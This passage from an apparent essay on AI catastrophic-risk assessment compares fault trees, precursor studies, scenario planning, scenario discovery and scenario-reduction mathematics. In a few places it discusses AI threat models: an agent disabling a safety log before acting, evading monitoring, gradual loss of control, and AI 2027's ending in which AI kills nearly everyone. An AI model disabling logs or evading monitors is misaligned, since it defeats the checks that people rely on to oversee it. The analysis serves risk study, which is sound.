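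The tree can also have gaps inside it, because it covers only the failures that analysts defined. The branch "engineer fails" logically includes every way the engineer could fail, but its 2% covers only the ways somebody thought of. A well-known experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start found that readers can't be relied on to notice what is missing. Lewis and colleagues called mathematical completeness "conceptually impossible" and thought analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to risk.

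Nuclear engineers have two ways to avoid overlooking accident sequences. One is to divide up the possibilities by logic instead of listing them from memory. The NRC argued that a plant has a known set of radioactive sources, that a large release can happen only if the fuel melts, and that physics limits the ways fuel can melt. A serious accident must therefore involve a failure to remove heat, whatever its cause. Fukushima fits this pattern, even though many analysts had underestimated the tsunami. The argument limits the kinds of accident an analysis can miss, but it provides little information about how often they happen. The NRC conceded that it could not prove it had included every sequence.

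The other is to study precursors, incidents that went part of the way towards an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that analysts can use a plant's risk model to judge how serious a real fault was, such as a broken emergency pump. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 incidents, each of which had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown. Together they imply about one meltdown in 50,000 reactor-years.

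Precursors can also expose a sequence that people have overlooked. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators turned down the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and its core did not melt. Anyone who had followed up the incident would have found a sequence much like the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later. But precursor estimates are not fully independent of the trees, because the chance that an incident would have become worse usually comes from the same risk model.

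### Adapting the method to AI

AI has precursors too. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate, but to weight it, an analyst would need to know how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as "severely limited".

The logical division is even harder to copy, because no single physical event has to happen before an AI system can do great harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA requires analysts to specify failure modes in advance, which they can't do for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment.

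Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they propose sampling the possibilities systematically. Their method sorts hazards by four aspects of a system and its surroundings: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (such as internet access) and the parts of life it could affect. Each aspect divides into finer categories, down to individual hazards at the fifth level. The upper levels are meant to cover everything, but these hazards are only examples, and assessors add their own.

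Assessors take one aspect of an AI system at a time, such as its knowledge of biology. They imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed and look for harms that become possible. They consider harm from an AI being good at something dangerous or bad at something important. In more thorough assessments, they also look at pairs of aspects. They then break each scenario into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities, as SaferAI does. The steps might be that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm.

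The assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. Using bands is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can justify, but it leaves the expected harm very uncertain. For example, a scenario in the severity band from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, could have an expected toll anywhere from 0.4 to 350 deaths. The likelihood scale also has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has no band for it.

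For each group of aspects, the final report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that milder scenarios would not hide the worst one. But a system with a hundred scenarios at level 6 gets the same score as a system with one, so the card can't show total harm. A separate table counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, which looks more like a loss distribution. An assessor who splits one scenario into five similar ones still makes the system look riskier, despite having learned nothing new.

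Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks by seven properties instead.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together |
| Polarity | One agent, or several that interact |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or feedback and cascades |
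| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or to outsiders as well |
| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of one |

These values make 192 combinations. Chin works through six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. All six are commonly discussed, and Chin chose the first three because developers already test for them. A grid meant to broaden the search therefore starts from much the same topics as the hand-picked lists. It can still prompt new ideas. For example, changing "intentional" to "unintentional" in the weapons case suggests an automated laboratory that releases a germ by mistake.

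The grid doesn't show how much of the harm those six risks account for. The size of the harm is not one of the seven dimensions, so a small fraud and a ruinous cyberattack can have identical descriptions. The labels also depend on judgement. Chin classifies the harm from weapons of mass destruction as mainly confined to those involved, but most victims of an engineered epidemic would be outsiders.

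### Open-ended systems and endless lists

Because there is no natural boundary, analysts cannot claim that a tree covers all the harm an AI model could do, and catastrophic harm in general has no list of necessary steps from which to build one. The problem is less serious for a tree that covers one specific harm, because analysts can build it from the steps that harm requires without knowing everything the model can do. A terrorist who wants to start an epidemic, for example, has to obtain a pathogen, produce enough of it and release it, whatever help an AI gives.

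Even a tree for a specific harm can have the wrong numbers if the AI system looks for weak points, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn it might. In the invented example, the log was down 1% of the time by chance. An agent that understood what the log was for might disable it first. If it succeeded in half its attempts, both safeguards would fail about five times a year instead of once in ten years. The tree would be the same, but its second cut set would hardly matter.

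Gradual loss of control may not fit into an event tree or a fault tree. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that these trees assume a clear trigger and a failed component. If a company lets its AI agents decide a little more each month until no employee can check their work, no component has failed and no single month was the initiating event. The paper proposes two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis maps who is supposed to control what and how their actions could become unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how ordinary variation in everyday work can build up into a hazard. Analysts may find scenarios with these methods that they would miss with a tree, but they would still have to estimate how likely those scenarios are.

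*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trees but adds open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a list of categories. In its example, a model that can read very long documents could help with a biological weapon by using material a user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. An analyst who had considered only what the model learned in training would have to revise the tree.

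These additions lengthen a list that may already be too long for anyone to assess. SaferAI asked each of its experts for 50 estimates per scenario. At that rate, one scenario for each of Chin's 192 combinations would require 9,600 estimates from every expert. Campos and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on the most severe and probable scenarios. That is sensible, but developers would have to judge severity and probability before doing the detailed work, which brings back much of the discretion that a systematic method was supposed to remove.

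Lewis and colleagues thought a real nuclear plant might have billions of possible accident sequences. Engineers leave out the very unlikely ones, which is safe only if there aren't too many of them. A hundred thousand omitted sequences, each with a yearly probability of one in a billion, would together add a yearly probability of one in 10,000, twice the study's total estimate for a core melt.

Plant risk analysts can also use the same figure for how often a pump fails in thousands of sequences, an advantage that AI analysts mostly lack. A plant with 500 components might need only a few thousand figures, however many sequences those components form. AI analysts could do something similar if they had reliable figures for steps that many scenarios share, such as getting past a model's safeguards or evading its monitoring. So far, the chance of success at each step depends heavily on who is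 attacking, which model they use and what defences they face, so most new scenarios need new estimates.

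## Scenario planning and its refusal of probabilities

Risk analysts who lack good figures usually estimate them anyway. Many corporate scenario planners refuse to, because they think a probability would spoil the scenario. They write a few contrasting stories about the future to change how managers think, and a story succeeds if it does this, even if it never comes true.

### Shell and the three miracles

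The best-known example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack led the scenario work from 1971 to 1981. Wack argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their worst errors come at turning points, when a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for American economic growth in 1982 was 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

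Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, combined two obvious uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios suggested simplistic, conflicting strategies and did not help anyone make decisions. He came to think that planners first had to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. For example, once heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, its effects will reach Benares within a week.

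Shell's planners found something similar in oil. Demand for Middle Eastern oil was rising fast, but countries with large reserves and small populations, such as Saudi Arabia, had little reason to pump more because they could not usefully spend much more money. The planners concluded that prices would jump, though they couldn't say exactly when or by how much.

Many managers still expected steady growth, so in 1972 the planners also wrote scenarios in which oil stayed plentiful. One of these needed three "miracles". Explorers would have to find huge reserves in every promising region at once, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and there could be no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each region at 30%. If there were three such regions and the finds were independent,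 the chance of finding enough in all three would be under 3%.

Wack's team used probabilities to discredit a scenario, although Wack wouldn't assign one to a scenario he wanted managers to consider. He also wrote that the scenarios with a supply shock had emerged as the most likely, which is a probability judgement without a number.

No more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wack decided that he needed to change how managers pictured the world, and he wrote the next set to do that. The oil embargo of October 1973 then convinced the remaining doubters. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say Shell ignored its early scenarios because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough senior leaders. This is one company's experience, and the most famous account of it comes from Wack, who was in charge of the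 scenarios.

### What a number would spoil

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) gives several reasons why Wack's successors leave out probabilities. Managers who see that one scenario is the most likely may prepare only for that one, even if another is far more dangerous. A number also looks more precise than the judgement behind it. And teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely on how likely it is, so asking for a figure can undermine the consensus the exercise was supposed to build.

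Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, replies that managers don't treat scenarios equally anyway, but favour the ones that suit their company's culture or their own hopes. He argues that having to assign probabilities makes them explain their reasoning, which colleagues can then criticise. At the research institute Battelle, his teams described the future with up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts estimated how likely each outcome was and how it would affect the others, and a computer worked out which combinations were most likely.

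He concludes that companies should use probabilities if they have the time and their managers are comfortable with them. But the scenario's purpose matters more than the managers' comfort, because estimating losses requires probabilities even though illustrating a possible future doesn't. The common advice to treat all scenarios as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, since taken literally it gives each of four scenarios a 25% chance and leaves no probability for any other future.

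### Four corners of a grid

The usual way to produce scenarios today is close to the one Wack gave up in France. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, note that researchers have called it the "standard" approach, although practitioners interpret it in different ways. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe the steps. A team lists the forces that could affect its organisation and groups those that influence each other. It picks the two groups with the greatest impact and uncertainty, and chooses two contrasting outcomes for each. These pairs form the axes of a grid, and the team writes a story for each of the four corners. Finally, it checks how its strategies would fare in each story.

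The corners are not a sample of possible futures. In a random sample, every future has a known chance of selection, whereas the team picks the corners because they are far apart. Suppose a workshop on AI chooses the pace of progress and the spread of powerful models as its axes. Each has a 10% chance of being very low, a 10% chance of being very high and an 80% chance of falling in between, and the two are independent. The four corners then cover only 4% of futures. Suppose also that a $100 billion disaster happens if both are very high, and never otherwise. Averaging the four stories gives a loss of $25 billion, but the expected loss is $1 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

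The choice of axes matters just as much. Ten uncertainties can form 45 pairs, and each pair would give a different set of four scenarios. Wright and Goodwin warn that the method may therefore restrict the variety of scenarios.

### How an extreme became business as usual

Climate research shows what can happen when a scenario without a probability becomes a reference for thousands of users. Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, but nobody does, so they share a few standard scenarios. In one of them, RCP8.5, emissions rise throughout the century, and the extra heating of the planet reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. An updated version is called SSP5-8.5.

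Users of RCP8.5 have never agreed on what kind of scenario it is. The team that developed it called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case" in 2011, as quoted in *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020). According to *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024), it was only ever a very high-end scenario for a world without climate policy. That paper also cites two of the best-known objections. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 relied on an implausible expansion of coal, and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The developers' 2011 description suggests that they share the blame with careless readers.

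The label affects how people use the scenario. An engineer can reasonably use RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive severe climate change, but a finance ministry that treated it as the expected outcome would probably overestimate the damage. *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026), a study of soil subsidence, still uses RCP8.5, but to represent "extreme" conditions, which is easier to defend.

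Probabilists think researchers should estimate how likely each level of emissions is. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) did this with a simple model of the world economy. Only a small fraction of its simulated futures had higher total emissions than SSP5-8.5, and two scenarios with lower emissions made better baselines. The result depends on the model, but it gives critics a specific estimate to dispute.

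In April 2026 the modellers retired the scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the replacements in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Their reason, quoted by Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), was that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends. The words "have become" imply that the scenario was once plausible, which Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had disputed. If its developers had given it a 5% chance in 2011, critics could have argued about that figure. "Plausible" has no agreed threshold, so both sides can claim that events have proved them right.

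President Trump responded that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Like those who had called RCP8.5 business as usual, he mistook a scenario for a forecast. Retiring RCP8.5 doesn't rule out extreme warming. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even with the new high scenario's lower emissions, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. *The worst case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the modellers also dropped their old best case.

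### Three thousand pathways

Collecting more scenarios does not by itself produce a probability distribution. For its latest assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gathered more than 3,000 pathways for future emissions and chose seven to illustrate different strategies. Among pathways likely to keep warming below 2°C, only 30% reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions this century. That figure is a share of the pathways researchers happened to submit, not a probability. In a presentation to climate negotiators, the IPCC (2023) said the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined".

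Some research teams submit far more pathways than others. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute, found that about half of the scenarios came from a single study. Each model has its own biases, such as relying heavily on one technology, so a team that submits hundreds of pathways can shift the collection's average.

Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, try to correct for this by giving each scenario i a weight:

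wᵢ = Rᵢ × Qᵢ / Dᵢ

Here R is the scenario's relevance to the question, Q is its quality, and D rises with the number of similar scenarios in the collection. Correcting for similarity among 97 pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot moved the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. The median year for carbon dioxide alone hardly changed. A date that moves by ten years when near-duplicates are discounted is a poor basis for a firm deadline. The weights are also not probabilities, and they can't account for scenarios that nobody submitted.

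The same would be true of a library of AI scenarios. If 400 of 1,000 stories involved an engineered epidemic, that could simply mean many authors worry about epidemics or read each other's work.

### Scenarios found by simulation

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, postpones the argument about probabilities. Analysts start with a proposed policy, run a computer model thousands of times under different assumptions, and mark the runs in which the policy fails. They then look for a simple description of the conditions those runs share, and use it as the scenario. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out this last step, scenario discovery, in 2010. Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that decision-makers can use the results to hedge against the conditions that would make their policy fail.

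The usual search algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range, makes the cut that most improves the share of failures inside, and repeats. Analysts judge the result by two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and one box contains 80 runs, 60 of them failures. Its coverage is 60% and its density is 75%. Shrinking the box usually raises density and lowers coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* describes a case with 882 runs, 89 of them of interest. The first box has 100% density but only 51% coverage, and it restricts six inputs, which is a lot for a policymaker to keep in mind. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018)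 adds that the algorithm tends to overfit, so some of a box's conditions may reflect chance patterns in the runs.

A policy that fails in 10% of runs doesn't necessarily have a 10% chance of failing, because analysts typically spread the runs evenly across the inputs' ranges, without regard to how likely each value is. But they can now ask whether the conditions in the box are likely enough to justify a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $2 billion a year and would prevent all the failures in the box, each of which costs $100 billion. If the runs inside the box are equally likely and 75% of them fail, the safeguard pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of those conditions exceeds 2.7%, which is 2 / (0.75 × 100). Committee members who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 30% can still agree to buy the safeguard, because both figures are above that threshold.

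Coverage in this sense counts every failure equally, so the 40 failures outside the box might include the most expensive one. The method also needs a model that can simulate when a policy fails. For AI, SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks might work. An analyst could vary the number of attackers and their chances of success to see when a proposed safeguard no longer keeps losses below a limit. There is no comparable model for loss of control.

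### AI futures from Whitehall and *AI 2027*

Most published scenarios for AI resemble Wack's stories more than simulations. In October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. The office built them from five uncertainties, including how capable AI would become, who would control it and how safe it would be. The scenarios ranged from a world where AI disappoints to one where highly capable systems behave unpredictably. The office presented them as an aid to policymaking, not as predictions, and gave them no probabilities. Five uncertainties with only two possible outcomes each would produce 32 combinations, so the five scenarios could only be examples.

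Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors said they aimed instead for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as its AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company races against China and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control. The authors said they were not recommending either course. They prepared with about 25 tabletop exercises and published separate forecasts to support the story's dates.

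Many readers took the title as the authors' best guess of when this would happen. The authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their median estimates were later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If someone gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 a 20% chance and every later year less than 20%, 2027 is the most likely year, yet there is a 70% chance that the event comes later or never. A story has to use one date, and readers remember that date better than the other possible dates.

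Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the story. Some critics attacked the forecasts behind its timeline, and others dismissed the whole story as science fiction. Because the story was meant as a prediction, it is fair to check its dates and trends against events, which would make little sense for Shell's three miracles. But one wrong detail would be weak evidence about the general danger, since the exact sequence was always extremely unlikely. The two endings also don't imply that the odds of survival are even.

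There is still a reason to write such a detailed story. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios*, quote Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, on how hard it is "to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. A general warning gives critics little to examine, whereas a sceptic can say which step in *AI 2027*'s chain would fail. But vivid detail may also make readers think an outcome is more likely than it is.

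### Thousands of rewritten stories

Language models can now write and score scenarios in large numbers. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. It started with three short stories about each harm, which GPT-4 had written in 2024. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. They suggested 31 for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in more than two billion ways.

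For each combination it tried, the system had a language model rewrite the stories as if those policies were in force. Another model, o3-mini, rated the severity and reach of the harm before and after. The combination's score was:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in perceived harm, C the total cost as judged by the research team, and D the average public support for the policies. The weights α, β and γ reflect how much the user cares about each. A genetic algorithm searched for high scores. For political manipulation, it began with about 200 random combinations, then kept mixing the better ones and making occasional random changes until it stopped finding improvements.

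| What the search valued | Average number of policies chosen | Average fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm reduction and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |

Three policies achieved about 95% of the reduction that eleven did. When the search did not account for cost, two-thirds of its runs included at least one policy that the team considered legally or technically impossible. Repeated runs often produced different combinations with similar scores, so Barnett and colleagues offer the combinations as starting points for debate.

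The ratings deserve some caution. The model's severity scores correlated at 0.79 with those of 109 people, which is high, but the test used only 18 stories, so the true figure could be between about 0.5 and 0.9. In an earlier and broader set of stories, the six or seven raters per story hardly agreed with one another. Claude models gave lower scores than o3-mini, but the reductions in harm were similar.

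A more basic problem is that the model that rewrites a story also determines whether the policy works in it. If the new story has readers paying attention to disclosure labels, it will contain less manipulation, whatever labels do in practice. The plausibility check did little to prevent this, since it removed fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm.

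The number of stories is also a poor measure of how much of the future the study covers. Scenario discovery holds a policy fixed and varies the world around it, whereas Barnett and colleagues vary the policy and reuse the same three stories for each harm. A policy that works in those three might fail in a fourth that nobody wrote. Adding more starting stories would be affordable, since a run for one harm cost $60 to $180, and a hundred times as many stories would cost $6,000 to $18,000 if costs rose in proportion. But 300 stories from one language model could all miss the same possibilities, much like hundreds of emissions pathways from one research team.

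## When a small set can replace a distribution

Adding scenarios doesn't guarantee a better picture of the future, and sometimes a handful is enough. A power grid operator, for example, has to decide which power stations to start before knowing how the day will turn out. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (Werner, Morales and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make that decision on a model grid with 300 nodes. Plans based on about five well-chosen scenarios cost only about 0.4% more, on average, than the best plan based on all of them. This result doesn't show whether five scenarios of AI harm could do as well.

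### Five premises

The best case for a small set of AI scenarios rests on five premises:

1. AI harms fall into a few families.
2. One scenario can represent each family.
3. Analysts know the weight of each scenario, at least roughly.
4. Different families rarely strike together, or the analysts have modelled the cases where they do.
5. What the set leaves out is small in loss as well as in number.

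If all five are true, the set gives roughly the right expected annual loss and roughly the right exceedance curve.

The European Code names four systemic risks, and CyberCube sorts insured losses into six families. Both lists are short, which seems to support the idea of a few families, but they only partly overlap, so the families may reflect the interests of whoever drew them up. A defender of small sets can reply that analysts should sort harms by outcome, such as deaths, stopped machines or lost money, instead of by cause. Nuclear engineers already group thousands of accident sequences by how much radioactivity they release, and a cause that nobody foresaw may still lead to an outcome on the list. This is a good reply for the size of losses, but it helps much less with their frequency, because estimating how often hospitals will lose their computers requires going back to the causes.

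One scenario per family can give exactly the right expected annual loss, however varied the family is, if analysts set the scenario's loss at the family's average. Suppose 90% of AI outages cost $1 billion and 10% cost $41 billion (invented figures). The average is $5 billion, so a single $5 billion outage gives the correct expected loss, but it badly misrepresents the tail because it leaves out the $41 billion outages. In practice, writers tend to describe a typical event, here the $1 billion outage, which makes even the expected loss 80% too low. Using two or three scenarios per family, from ordinary to severe, would fix much of this, and six families would still need no more than 18 scenarios.

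The weights are a bigger problem. Analysts can estimate the rates of fraud, ransomware and cloud outages from past events and correct them within a few years, but engineered pandemics have no track record. In the invented table of eight AI event families, different guesses at the pandemic's rate changed the expected annual loss almost tenfold. Even for ransomware, SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes disagreed by a factor of more than ten. Many decisions, such as choosing a safeguard, depend only on whether a rate is above or below some break-even point, but an insurer setting a premium still needs an estimate of the rate itself.

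AI harms can strike together because they share a cause. Two independent events with a 5% yearly chance each will both occur in only 0.25% of years. But if criminals steal the files of a powerful model and use it for both fraud and sabotage, the chance of both in one year could be close to 5%. If the two losses add up, the expected loss stays the same, but the worst years become much more common. The combined loss may also be greater than the sum of the two, as when malware shuts down hospitals during an epidemic. Six families of harm can combine in 57 ways, so modelling a few shared causes, such as a stolen model or a failed provider, is more practical than listing every combination. This makes the premise one of the easier ones to repair.

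The last premise is the hardest to defend. In the same table, most of the expected loss came from a few rare events, so a set of scenarios could cover nearly everything that happens and still miss most of the harm. The best reply is that something often caps the loss. Suppose an insurer's AI policies can never pay out more than $2 billion a year. If events outside its scenarios have at most a 1% chance of causing claims in any year, they add at most $20 million to its expected annual loss. The insurer would have to estimate that 1% by judgement, because a few years without such an event are weak evidence that the rate is so low. A government has no such cap, because it could lose everything and everyone in the country.

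The case for using a small set of scenarios is fairly good for an insurer with capped policies against familiar harms such as fraud and outages. It is weak for anyone who has to consider all the harm AI could do, mainly because the scenarios' weights are unknown and the set leaves out so much harm.

### Choosing a few scenarios from many

There is also a mathematical theory of how to choose a small set of scenarios. Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, start with a long list of scenarios that already have probabilities and look for a short list, with new probabilities, that is as close as possible to the long one.

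They measure closeness by transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance. Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, gives a geographical picture of the problem. People live all over a region, and a planner has to choose a few points so that the average distance from a person to the nearest point is as small as possible. In scenario reduction, probability takes the place of people:

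W(P, Q) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P is the full distribution and Q the reduced one. πᵢⱼ is the amount of probability moved from the original scenario xᵢ to the kept scenario yⱼ, and d is the distance between them. The minimum is over all ways of moving probability that turn P into Q.

This distance, W, limits the error in an average. If moving from one scenario to another changes the cost by at most K per unit of distance between them, the expected cost under the short list differs from the true expected cost by at most K × W (Pflug and Pichler, 2026, *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes*).

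Finding the best short list is usually too slow, so Dupačová and her colleagues proposed a shortcut called forward selection:

1. For each scenario, suppose it is the only one kept, and calculate the average distance to it from all the others, weighted by their probabilities. Keep the scenario with the smallest average.
2. For each remaining scenario, calculate what the average distance to the nearest kept scenario would be if it joined the list. Add the one that gives the smallest average.
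3. Repeat step 2 until the list is long enough.
4. Give the probability of each dropped scenario to the nearest kept one.

This example reduces five possible yearly losses from AI-run fraud to two. The figures are invented, and the distance between two scenarios is the difference between their losses.

| Loss ($bn) | Probability | Average distance if kept alone | Average distance if added to the $2bn scenario |
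|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 2.6 | already kept |
| 4 | 20% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 19% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1% | 36.0 | 2.2 |

The first round keeps the $2 billion loss and the second adds the $10 billion loss. The $1 billion and $4 billion losses are closer to $2 billion, so their probabilities are added to its own, for a total of 80%. The $40 billion loss is closer to $10 billion, which gets the remaining 20%. The expected loss falls from $4 billion to $3.6 billion, an error of 10%, but the average loss in the worst 1% of years falls from $40 billion to $10 billion.

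The worst loss disappeared because moving 1% of the probability adds little to the measured difference between the distributions, even over a long distance. Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework* that methods designed to match the overall distribution often discard rare, extreme scenarios.

Dupačová and colleagues tested forward selection on 729 scenarios for a week's electricity demand. They measured each short list's accuracy against the best single scenario, which counted as 0% accurate. About half the scenarios gave about 90% accuracy, and ten scenarios, less than 2% of the total, still gave about 50%. Going from five scenarios to 50 reduced the distance from the full set by only 45%. Forward selection works well in practice, but Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Scenario Reduction Revisited* that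 its distance from the full set can exceed any fixed multiple of the best possible distance.

For AI, the main obstacle comes before step 1, because scenario reduction needs a full distribution to start from and nobody has one for AI harms. The electricity planners could generate their 729 scenarios from a statistical model fitted to a year of recorded demand. If someone builds an event catalogue for AI, the method could pick a good short list from it, but the list would leave out anything missing from the catalogue.

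### How the error depends on the number of scenarios

Even with the full distribution in hand, a short list may not come close to it. The reason is easiest to see with evenly spaced points. Halving the gaps between points takes about twice as many along a line, four times as many on a square and eight times as many in a cube. In general, if k scenarios are as well placed as possible in a space with d dimensions, the transport distance shrinks roughly like this:

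W ≈ C × k^(−1/d)

C is a constant that depends on the distribution. This result is Zador's theorem. With seven dimensions, halving the error takes 2⁷, or 128, times as many scenarios. A developer who started with ten would need 1,280 to halve the error and 163,840 to halve it again.

The size of a loss is a single number, so d is 1 for someone who already knows the loss distribution and only wants to summarise it. Someone analysing AI harms has to work out the losses from the circumstances that produce them, such as the model's capability, the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences, so d is greater than 1. Chin's seven properties of AI risk are categories, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but an analyst could easily list seven measurable factors.

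Aydin sets out the theorem's conditions. The tail must not be too heavy. For the transport distance used here, it is enough that a scenario's distance from a fixed point, raised to some power slightly above 1, has a finite average. The distribution must also spread out in all d dimensions. If the scenarios lie on a curve or surface inside the larger space, only the dimension of that curve or surface counts. This lower dimension is the best hope for small sets of AI scenarios. If attackers' skill, speed and reach all rise together with the capability of the models they use, seven factors might behave like two, and halving the error would take only four times as many scenarios. Nobody yet has the data to show that the factors behave this way.

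Zador's theorem also describes what happens as k becomes large, so it says little about a list of exactly five. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues give a limit that applies to any number. They consider n equally likely scenarios, all within a distance of 1 from a central point, and ask how far they can be from the best list of m scenarios. If distances are averaged by squaring them first and taking the root at the end, the answer is:

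worst-case distance = √[(n − m) / (n − 1)]

For 1,000 scenarios, this is 1 for a list of one and 0.998 for a list of five, so in the worst case, four extra scenarios reduce the error by only 0.2%. The worst case is a set in which every scenario is equally far from every other, so none is a good stand-in for another. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues found evidence that this is the norm in high dimensions.

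For the tail average, the possible error is much larger. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, proved that if W is the transport distance between two loss distributions, their averages over the worst share α of years satisfy:

difference in tail averages ≤ W / α

For the worst 0.5% of years, α is 0.005, so the difference can be up to 200 times W. The tail average covers only one two-hundredth of the probability, so an error confined to that part affects the tail average 200 times as much as the overall average. If a scenario set is $50 million from the true distribution, its expected annual loss is wrong by at most $50 million, but its tail average could be wrong by $10 billion.

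This is an upper limit, and the actual error is often smaller. In the fraud example, W was $1 billion and α was 1%, so the limit was $100 billion. The actual error was $30 billion, because only $0.3 billion of the distance came from moving the worst loss and the rest came from moving ordinary losses.

The result holds for any tail shape, as long as both distributions have a finite average, but it applies to distances between losses. For distances between the circumstances behind the losses, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, add the condition that the loss must not jump when the circumstances change slightly. Some AI harms probably break this condition. An outbreak of an engineered germ dies out if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, but can spread around the world if that number is 1.1, so two nearly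 identical scenarios could differ by millions of deaths.

### What heavy tails change

Heavy tails help the case for a small set in one way and hurt it in another. They help because a few events account for most of the harm. For a Pareto distribution, the worst share q of events accounts for this share of the expected loss:

q^(1 − 1/α)

Here α is the exponent of the distribution, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, the worst 1% of events account for less than 5% of the expected loss. If α is 1.1, they account for 66%, and the worst 0.01% account for 43%. Someone who could pick out those events could cover much of the expected loss with a short list.

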